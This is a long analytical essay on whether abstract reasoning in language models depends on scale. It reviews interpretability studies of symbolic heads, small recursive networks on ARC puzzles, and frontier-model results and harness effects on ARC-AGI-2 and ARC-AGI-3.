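3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* turn the mark back into a token. In the last line A stands for ks, so the model writes ks.

The middle stage works with the marks instead of the actual words, much as algebra uses a letter such as x to stand for any number. Many psychologists had doubted that a network could learn to do this without built-in machinery for symbols.

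To test the first stage, the team made a second prompt from the same tokens, but with the ABB rule:

```
ilege  iac    iac
yi     ptest  ptest
ixe    ks     ?
```

The answer is again ks, and each complete example ends in the same token as before. The team then ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the output of chosen heads, at the third token of each example, with their output from the second prompt. The word is the same in both prompts, so the swap should change nothing if those heads carried only the word. If they carried the mark, the model should switch to ABB and lean towards ixe. It did lean towards ixe, but only for a fairly small number of heads. Similar swaps at the end of the prompt identified the heads of the other two stages.

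The team also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effect, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least relevant heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much. Together, the swaps and these tests are much better evidence than a correlation, because they show that the model's answers depend on these heads.

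A simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens, so the heads' outputs contained a general version of the rule. The outputs also retained some information about the particular tokens, so the marks are not perfectly abstract.

Yang and colleagues repeated the search in 12 more models. All the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models had the three stages and made almost no mistakes when given ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did badly and showed no robust sign of the first stage. They also found the same three stages when models solved letter strings and simple word analogies, such as those based on opposites. However, the heads that mattered for word analogies were often different from those that mattered for the other two tasks, so the models seem to reuse a general strategy but not a single mechanism for every analogy.

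These results support the idea that prediction can produce general procedures. None of the 13 models had reasoning training of the kind used for o1, and nobody designed the heads to handle abstract marks. Anyone who claims that language models only match surface patterns has to explain why changing a mark changes the answer even when every word stays the same.

The results are less clear on whether there is a separate faculty. They count against one that general training can't supply, but Yang and colleagues may have found specialised machinery for abstraction, which could also be called a faculty. They say their results partly vindicate the old view that human-like reasoning needs symbols. The removal test measured only the damage to ABA and ABB patterns, not how well the model could still predict ordinary text without those heads. If it could still do that well, the heads would look more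 like a separate faculty.

The experiments also don't show that this mechanism solves ARC tasks. On an ABA pattern, the model has to choose between two tokens already in the prompt. An ARC task may require it to pick out objects, decide which of their properties matter and combine several operations. Keeping track of which object plays which role would help, but a solver needs other abilities too.

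### Size, variety and examples

Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Their comparison can't separate the two, though model size is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-2 and Gemma-2, because the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights and the smallest Gemma-2 model has about 2 billion. Among the models that had the mechanism, nearly all the scores were perfect, so they can't show whether it works better in larger models.

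*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested the causes directly by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Most had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with about 90 million weights. To measure how much a network relied on abstract marks, Li and Webb replaced one rule's mark with the other's and recorded the "flip rate", which is how often the answer changed to match.

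| What the team varied | Least variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same role | All | about 0% | None | 98% |

Variety made the difference in every case. The networks in the last row scored almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, whatever their flip rate. If a token always plays A in training, a network can learn that fact instead of the rule. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, such networks failed if the vocabulary had 100 tokens but passed if it was much larger, presumably because learning thousands of separate facts is harder than learning one rule. Branwen's argument about addition predicts this result. It also means that a high score on a test that closely resembles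 the training data may not show that a network has learned the rule.

The design of the network mattered little. When Li and Webb removed several features of attention that had seemed useful for handling symbols, flip rates stayed at about 90% or more. A plain network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. These results count against the view that a network needs built-in mechanisms for handling symbols, at least for a rule this simple.

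The experiment supports the scaling case on breadth of data, which Amodei also emphasises, but not on size. A network with the design of the smallest GPT-2 was large enough once the training data required the mechanism, and Al-Saeedi and Härmä found in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template. But these networks were trained only on such patterns, whereas a language model has to learn the skill from ordinary text, which may well take a larger network. Li and Webb also reproduced only the first of the three stages. Their networks applied the rule by a simpler method, perhaps because they had so few rules to learn.

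*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel) examines what the examples in a prompt add once a model has the mechanism. Wessel traced the three stages in three families of models and found them operating well before the models became accurate. Going from one example to ten increased the effect of individual heads by up to eight times. Copying internal activity from prompts with more examples into a prompt with only one raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Copying it into a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Wessel concludes that the mechanism for following such rules is already in the weights, and that the examples supply its input.

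That finding fits Chollet's theory of stored templates surprisingly well, since ABA is a template with two slots. The experiments show that the slots are general, which is more than many sceptics expected, but they don't show that a model can build a template it doesn't already have. His complaint about efficiency also still stands. In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns like ABA to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Li and Webb's networks had to see about 100,000 examples before the marks fully controlled their answers.

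## Small models with high scores: is scale needed at all?

Li and Webb's networks had about 90 million weights and learned one simple kind of rule. In 2025, several teams trained even smaller networks on ARC puzzles. One with 7 million weights scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, while DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion, scored 15.8%, though on a different set of tasks. Such a high score from so small a network raises the question of how much abstraction depends on scale.

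Four systems matter most here. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a network of the same name (HRM), built at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) introduced VARC, which treats the puzzles as pictures. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduced CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is solving. The table also includes STRM, a variant of TRM from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026).

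| System | Weights | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle being solved | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | ARC and ConceptARC tasks, including the examples of the test puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | about 7 million | Same as TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| HRM | 27 million | Same kind as TRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| VARC | 18 million | 400 ARC tasks with about 400,000 example pairs, then the examples of the puzzle being solved | 54.5% | 8.3% |
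| VARC, several networks voting | 73 million | Same as VARC | 60.4% | 11.1% |

All the ARC-AGI-1 scores come from the public evaluation tasks, which researchers can consult while designing a system. ARC Prize also tested HRM on the semi-private sets, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. A similar drop would leave TRM at about 36% on ARC-AGI-1, still more than twice R1's score.

### How the Tiny Recursive Model revises a draft

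TRM works with three things: the input grid, a draft of the answer, and a set of working numbers that don't form a readable grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau calls them x, y and z. A single network with two layers does all the work:

1. It combines x, y and z to update the working numbers z, and repeats this six times.
2. It combines y and z, without x, to write a new draft y.
3. It goes through the first two steps three times, which makes one round of improvement.
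4. It starts the next round from the y and z it has just produced, for up to 16 rounds.

TRM runs the same small network 7 × 3 × 16, or 336, times. The correct answer to the mirror puzzle has the rows 0 0 4, 0 4 0 and 0 1 4. An early draft might have 0 1 0 as its last row, but a later round can change the final 0 to a 4 because TRM rewrites the whole grid each time. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and can't go back to change a digit.

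During training, a program compares the draft with the correct grid after every round and adjusts the weights. This trains the network to improve drafts of any quality, including its own bad ones.

TRM doesn't receive the example pairs when it answers, so it has to learn the rule beforehand. Each puzzle has an ID, a list of 512 adjustable numbers that the network receives along with the input grid. Training on the two examples of the mirror puzzle adjusts this ID and the shared weights until together they turn each input into its output. The network then gets the test grid with the same ID. This is fair because the examples are there to be learned from and the training data leaves out the test answers. The ID is essential. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a trained TRM was given blank or random IDs, its score fell from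 40% to zero.

TRM also processes about 1,000 rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured versions of each puzzle and submits its most common answers. In the same tests, it scored only 29.25% when it answered the original version once.

TRM is larger than the figure of 7 million adjustable numbers suggests, because that figure can't include its puzzle IDs. Every version of every puzzle has its own ID. With 960 tasks, 1,000 versions of each and 512 numbers per ID, the IDs add roughly 490 million adjustable numbers. Even with these included, TRM has less than a thousandth as many as R1, but it uses a lot of computation on each puzzle. Answering one puzzle takes about 336,000 runs of the network. Training took around three days on four NVIDIA H100 processors, or about 43 minutes of processor time for each of the 400 evaluation tasks.

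### What mattered in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM revises drafts too, but it uses two networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. Wang and colleagues based this design on how brain regions work at different speeds, and credited it with HRM's success. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested that explanation by changing one part at a time.

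HRM's two-speed design mattered little. ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind language models, with the same number of weights. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task.

Repeated revision mattered much more. A single revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with 16 passes but limited to one when answering still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar in TRM, which scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last. On ARC, then, revision seems to help mostly by improving training, and less by improving an answer step by step.

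The altered versions of each puzzle also helped, though 300 versions worked nearly as well as 1,000. HRM had trained on examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns each test puzzle from that puzzle's own examples, much as CompressARC does. However, HRM still trained on the 400 evaluation puzzles together, so training on some may have helped it solve others.

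These experiments kept the network the same size, yet the score changed by a factor of two. This is some evidence against Amodei's view that clever methods matter very little. A proponent of scaling could answer that more passes mean more computation, which counts as scale in the broad sense, but this explains only part of the gain from better methods. Glass and colleagues gave STRM the same number of weights and the same computation per training step as TRM. STRM's best score on very hard sudokus was 92.1%, compared with 88.3% for TRM, a modest gain that came from the design alone.

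### More weights, more data and a better view of the grid

The VARC experiments include a clean test of size, which the scores of commercial models do not. Hu and colleagues trained the same kind of network at three sizes on the same data. It scored 44.4% with 6 million weights, 54.5% with 18 million, and 53.0% with 66 million. The largest network did better on its training puzzles but no better on new ones, so it had learned too much of the training puzzles' detail. A second type of network also gained little at larger sizes, scoring 47.5% with 17 million weights and 48.3% with 55 million.

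TRM gave a similar result on sudokus, scoring 87.4% with two layers and 79.5% with four. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that there was too little data for a larger network. Proponents of scaling would agree, since their theory has always required data to grow along with size. These results contradict the idea that adding weights is enough by itself.

VARC also shows how much varied data can contribute. It first trains on 400 other tasks, with about 1,000 extra example pairs for each, then trains for about 70 seconds on the test puzzle's examples before answering. It scored 54.5% with the earlier training and 26.4% without it. This 28-point gain is much larger than the 10 points HRM gained from other tasks, perhaps because VARC had many more examples of each rule.

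The same system provides some of the best evidence for the handicap explanation. Hu and colleagues' first version treated the grid as a single line of cells and scored about 27%. They then gave the network each cell's horizontal and vertical position, let it read small square patches instead of single cells, and trained it on puzzles that were shifted and enlarged on a bigger canvas. These changes doubled the score without adding weights or new puzzles. Enlargement alone added 6.2 points. o1-mini had failed when anokas enlarged the grids in the same way, so practice with enlarged grids evidently helps a network cope with them.

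However, the line of text may not be the main problem. Removing only the two-dimensional positions from the finished system lowered its score from 54.5% to 51.0%. Much of the improvement came from teaching the network that a rule stays the same when a shape moves or grows, which is arguably part of understanding the rule. Because VARC is a small network trained from scratch, its results can't show how much the input format hurt GPT-4o's performance. Perception tests on general models address that question.

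The VARC result that can be used to defend the early language models may also weaken the case for scale. If an 18-million-weight network can solve half the puzzles once they are presented in a suitable form, a better representation of the grid could explain a good part of the rise on ARC-AGI-1, and the rise would then be weaker evidence for large models. The voting version of VARC matched the human average of 60.2% in the study by LeGris and colleagues. *RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) raised the score to 62.6% by keeping the network's information about the rule separate from its information about the grid.

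### Learning from a single puzzle

CompressARC uses the least training data of the small models. It starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's known grids. It relies on the idea that the shortest description of a puzzle probably contains its rule. For example, one could describe the mirror puzzle by listing every cell of every grid, but listing only the inputs and adding "reverse each row" is shorter and also gives the missing answer.

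A computer can't try every possible description, so Liao and Gu trained a network to reproduce the known grids while penalising it for the amount of information it used. After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, it solved 20% of the evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the public training tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that the method scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC learns from almost no data, but it has a good deal of built-in knowledge. The network handles rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of a puzzle the same way, and it includes operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Its designers consulted the public training puzzles to choose these features. An ordinary image network trained under the same restrictions scored 0.75%, so CompressARC's design accounts for nearly all of its success. Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill that comes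 from built-in knowledge, so by that definition the 20% score is less remarkable than the lack of training data suggests.

Liao and Gu also list a brute-force search that scored 40% on the private evaluation tasks, about what HRM scored on the public ones.

### Sufficient or necessary

Critics of the scaling case conclude that scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't correlate with scale. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, write that HRM challenged the conventional view that reasoning requires massive scale, and Liao and Gu make a similar point about massive pretraining. In the table, the number of weights predicts the score poorly.

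A proponent can reply that the scaling case is only that scale is sufficient for abstraction, meaning that large models with enough of the right training will acquire it. Small models that solve such puzzles don't contradict this, because they show only that scale isn't necessary. To refute the claim, a critic needs large, well-trained models that fail.

The proponent can add that these small systems only solve puzzles. HRM can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples and learned an ID for it. The designers also train a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and sometimes have to change its design. The version of TRM that was best at sudoku scored 0% on mazes and 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The large models that now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 also write programs and answer questions about law. Scale may be needed to combine abstraction with such other abilities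 in one model.

Both replies are fair, but they help the scaling case less than they seem to. The claim that scale is sufficient still needs its own evidence, and size with ordinary pretraining didn't provide it, since GPT-4.5 scored only 10.3%. The second reply also weakens the proponents' best-known evidence. If a system that can do nothing else reaches 45% or 60% after practising on ARC tasks, a score in that range doesn't show general ability in a model that has had similar practice. This objection is weaker for the released version of o3, which OpenAI had not trained directly on ARC.

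The small systems also give some support to Chollet's complaint that language models are frozen when they answer. All of them adjust their weights to the examples of each test puzzle, which is how they get by with so little other knowledge. So far this has worked much better on ARC-AGI-1 than on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Even among small models, the best ARC-AGI-2 result came from a bigger network with more training. The Universal Reasoning Model scored 16.0%, the highest that Glass and colleagues list for a network of this family. It has twice as many layer blocks as TRM and STRM and trained for twice as many passes through the data as STRM.

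## Harder successors: the predictions tested on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Large models also did badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on it, although it had reached 53% on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026 the best models were above 90%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that no model could play in March. Both benchmarks came out after Branwen and Chollet had stated their theories, so they can be used to test the theories' predictions. The scaling case predicts that stronger models will start higher on a new type of puzzle. If abstraction is a separate faculty, every model should start near zero and improve mainly through practice.

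### ARC-AGI-2: harder rules in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 still uses coloured grids and a few examples, but a rule may have several steps, or give a shape a meaning that the solver has to work out. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 300 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task. ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task was solvable.

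The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24% with a model of only 4 billion weights. In July 2026, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that GPT-5.6 also passed 90% and that the charts for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 now look the same.

This rise undermined at least one confident conclusion. In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* noted that language models scored above 90% on many parts of MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that breadth of knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal", or independent. Four months later, models of the same general kind did well on both. The two could still be separate abilities that companies improved separately, but a gap that closed so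 quickly is poor evidence that such models lack the capacity for fluid reasoning.

However, ARC-AGI-2 uses the same type of puzzle as ARC-AGI-1, and developers can mass-produce practice for it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a developer has a model invent and solve puzzles, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, hardly any unpublished task would differ much from those the model had practised. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with both grid benchmarks, whether or not companies intended it.

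The direct evidence for that belief is thin. The main piece is Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code, which shows that the model had seen ARC data but not how much the data helped. GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its ARC-AGI-2 score when symbols replaced the digits, which also suggests familiarity with the format. The NVIDIA team did show that the method works, by combining computer-generated puzzles with training on each test puzzle's examples. The climb from 3% to 90% therefore supports only a weak form of the training claim, that training makes models good at harder puzzles of a kind they may have practised.

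### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 changes the format to interactive games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. The player is not told the controls or the goal. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner, and must discover this by trying things. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

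ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 of them, uses 55 to test commercial models (the semi-private set), and keeps 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so scores on public and private games aren't comparable. ARC Prize also tried to avoid games that were too alike. It suspected two games were too alike if one program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

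The score depends on how many actions a model takes, compared with people who were also playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and a model needs 100, the model earns (10/100)², or 1%. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the number of actions a person needs, so any level a model completes earns at least 4%. A model that uses fewer actions than people can earn a small bonus, but this can't make up for levels it fails.

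Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that clears the first two levels with twice as many actions as a person scores a quarter of 3/15, or 5%. One that clears the first four with as many actions as a person scores 10/15, or 67%. The second model clears twice as many levels with half as many actions per level, but its score is about thirteen times as high. Large jumps in score can therefore reflect smaller changes in skill.

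ARC Prize penalizes extra actions because blind exploration can solve many levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing and only systematically maps the states it has visited. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games, far more than agents built on the leading language models.

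Scoring 100% is also harder than "humans can solve 100%" suggests. A game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and the human baseline for each level is roughly the median among only the testers who completed it. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90% is probably much too high.

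### From below 1% to 99.9%

These scores are from the semi-private games. The models before Astra ran with the official harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok-4.20 | 0.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
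| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March scores come from a revised version of the paper. At launch, when the human standard was still the second-best of ten players, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported slightly different scores, such as 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The news site EconoTimes repeated Astra's two results at the end of October 2026 and reported no higher score.

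The launch scores fit the separate-faculty prediction. Models that could write software and solve contest mathematics started near zero on games that ordinary people could learn in a few minutes. But Chollet and colleagues say that ARC Prize designs every generation of the benchmark to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If the designers look for tasks that current models can't do, the low launch scores are partly a result of that selection. The scores show that such weaknesses still exist, but not how common they are.

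ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives better evidence because it examines how two models failed. ARC Prize collected 160 recorded runs and had AI programming assistants compare each model's reasoning with a winning strategy, and people then checked the findings. Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what the key was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pour or dip paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored zero.

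Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on the wrong idea. Sometimes they won a level with a false theory and kept using it in the next. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions because it believed a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push and match shapes, and it never recovered.

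These failures fit Chollet's account very well. A model that mistakes an unfamiliar game for Tetris has retrieved a stored template that looks similar, and one that can't combine turning and dipping has failed to build a new program from two pieces. Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory and kept to it, while GPT-5.5 more often named the right idea but then kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing. A person who couldn't remember the reasons for an earlier conclusion might behave similarly.

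### OpenAI's two settings

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had indeed been losing its reasoning between actions. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

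The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even without separators, only about 42 frames would fit. After a few hundred actions, most of the game would no longer be in the model's context.

OpenAI reran the public games with the same model weights but with two settings it already uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarizes older context instead of cutting it off when the context gets too long.

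| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Private reasoning kept and old context summarized | 38.3% |
| Average human tester, as estimated by OpenAI | 48% |

The model got the higher score with about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to start from scratch. It now finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

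The token count makes this result unusually informative. Most gains in this field come with more computation, so it's hard to tell whether a model got better conditions or just more chances. Here the score tripled while the model produced fewer tokens. It's hard to see how memory could have helped a model that never found any rules, since it would have had nothing worth remembering. GPT-5.6 Sol must have been working out parts of these games and then losing what it had worked out.

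OpenAI reports a score only for the two settings together, so we can't tell which mattered more. It also has an interest in a better result, although any customer can use the same settings. Even with its memory intact, the model still scored below the average tester on the easier set of games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games, so the two scores don't show which model plays better.

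In a response that The Decoder added to the same article, Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost clearly.

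ARC Prize has since tested with two harnesses. The Standard harness treats all models alike and carries forward only the visible notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its maker's own features for managing context, which for Astra means the two settings from OpenAI's experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's semi-private scores with each, at six levels of reasoning effort:

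| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning effort made almost no difference. With the Standard harness, it raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%, so longer thinking on each move can partly replace memory of earlier thinking. Unexpectedly, the model scored much higher with reasoning turned off than at low effort. A plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does all its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of the thinking is private and gets lost.

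### Is forgetting a handicap like serialization?

Removing a model's memory has the same main effect as serializing a puzzle into a long line of digits. In both cases, the same weights do much better on the same puzzles under other conditions, so the lower score understates what the model can work out. Lost memory is a better excuse in one way, because the official harness removed old frames and the reasoning about them, whereas serialization leaves all the information in the prompt, even if in an awkward form. People would also play badly if they forgot their thoughts after every move, and ARC Prize's human testers kept theirs.

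However, memory is one of the abilities the games are meant to test. Chollet and colleagues listed it alongside exploration and planning, whereas ARC-AGI-1 was not designed to test whether models can read brackets. The official harness also told each model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. A model could have written its theory of the game there, much as a reasoning model can redraw a grid in its chain of thought. ARC Prize argues for keeping the Standard harness because it provides all the information a player needs, and because a future general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

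Astra's results partly support this. With only its own notes, it scored 62.7% on the games where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Later models had overcome the problem of large grids in the same way, by getting better at the task in its original format. But Astra still lost more than a third of its score without its usual memory, so the handicap affected even the best model.

The handicap explanation, which originally covered only perception and serialization, must therefore be broadened to cover ARC-AGI-3. In 2025, an online commenter attributed failures on these games to perception. One later test supports this, because a model understood scenes from the games far better when it received computed relations instead of a list of cells. In OpenAI's experiment, however, the score tripled even though the frames were unchanged.

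### The harness that worked on one game

ARC Prize thinks it has evidence that perception was not the bottleneck. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest, which the researchers had not seen. One team, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of past frames and actions. With this harness, the model solved all three target games in about as many actions as people take.

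*ARC-AGI-3* reports Opus 4.6's scores on two of the other games. On a variant of TR87, it scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize infers that models can read the frames well enough, since the right strategy is enough for them to win in the usual format. It also infers that success with a purpose-built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

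The test does not fully support the first inference. The Duke harness let Opus 4.6 analyse frames with code, so the model didn't have to pick objects out of thousands of numbers unaided. Python had helped o3 with pictures of ConceptARC puzzles in the same way. The 97.1% score proves that the text contained everything the model needed, but not that the model could read it without tools. The zero on BP35 is better evidence for ARC Prize's view, because the same tools did not help at all there. Unless the scenes in BP35 are especially hard to decode, the model must have lacked something other than access to the frames.

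The second inference has a different problem. The Decoder described TR87 as a known environment, but the researchers had worked with three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. If TR87 was new to them, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Either way, two games are too few to show how often such a method works.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested a later harness on all the public games. It had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. They report scores of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% for a combination of Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified these scores. The team also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the total.

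Like Greenblatt's method on ARC-AGI-1, this suggests that models with low official scores had much of the necessary skill but didn't organize it well on their own. But it is weak evidence about new games, because the designers could study the public ones. ARC Prize made the same point by publishing a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

### What the successful runs looked like

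According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 was the first model ARC Prize had seen turn games into algebra, and it wrote its own equations for reflections. It completed five public games that no model had beaten before, four of them at least as efficiently as people.

Astra went further and invented a compact notation for each game, which it used to record where objects were, how they behaved and what to do next. One plan, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, lists in order the changes it planned to make to the two mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. In a separate setup where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. It began with one for finding a path, added others for fighting and for moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what it saw.

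These notes are close to what Chollet said language models couldn't do. Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but never combined the two. Astra wrote down such effects as rules and chained them into plans. A proponent of scaling can point out that Astra is a language model with further training and does this without the separate program search that Chollet recommended. A critic can answer that a model which writes and tests programs is doing program synthesis in a different way. Their only remaining disagreement would be about where the abstraction came from, not what it requires.

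With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize admits that before launch it had expected even an AI that solved a game to need far more exploration than a person. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

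The comparison somewhat favors Astra. The score counts only moves, so a model can think at length before each one without penalty. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they completed, which gave them an incentive to finish but not to save moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

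If we count only the experience gained inside each game, Astra is now a more efficient learner than the median person. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also includes earlier experience, and the action score leaves out everything Astra learned in training. If its training included thousands of similar games, its small number of actions would be much less impressive.

### General skill or practice at games

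OpenAI and Anthropic could have trained on such games. A game with a clear win condition suits reasoning training because a program can reward the model for winning. ARC Prize tries to keep systems prepared for ARC-AGI-3 off its official list, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain. The Decoder considers such training plausible, since Anthropic developed the model after the format became public.

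The timing is less suspicious than it seems. ARC Prize had released three preview games in July 2025, eight months before the models of March 2026 scored below 1%, so knowing the format was evidently not enough to do well. However, companies may have started serious training on such games only after the launch, when low scores became embarrassing.

Witness, a private set of puzzle games created by Guanghan Ning, provides a partial check. Ning found that Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on data from the same genre.

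The most telling detail is that Opus 5 stated the rules before its first move. It can't have discovered them by exploring, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle. That is crystallized skill, and it would raise a score on any benchmark whose games share mechanics with the training data.

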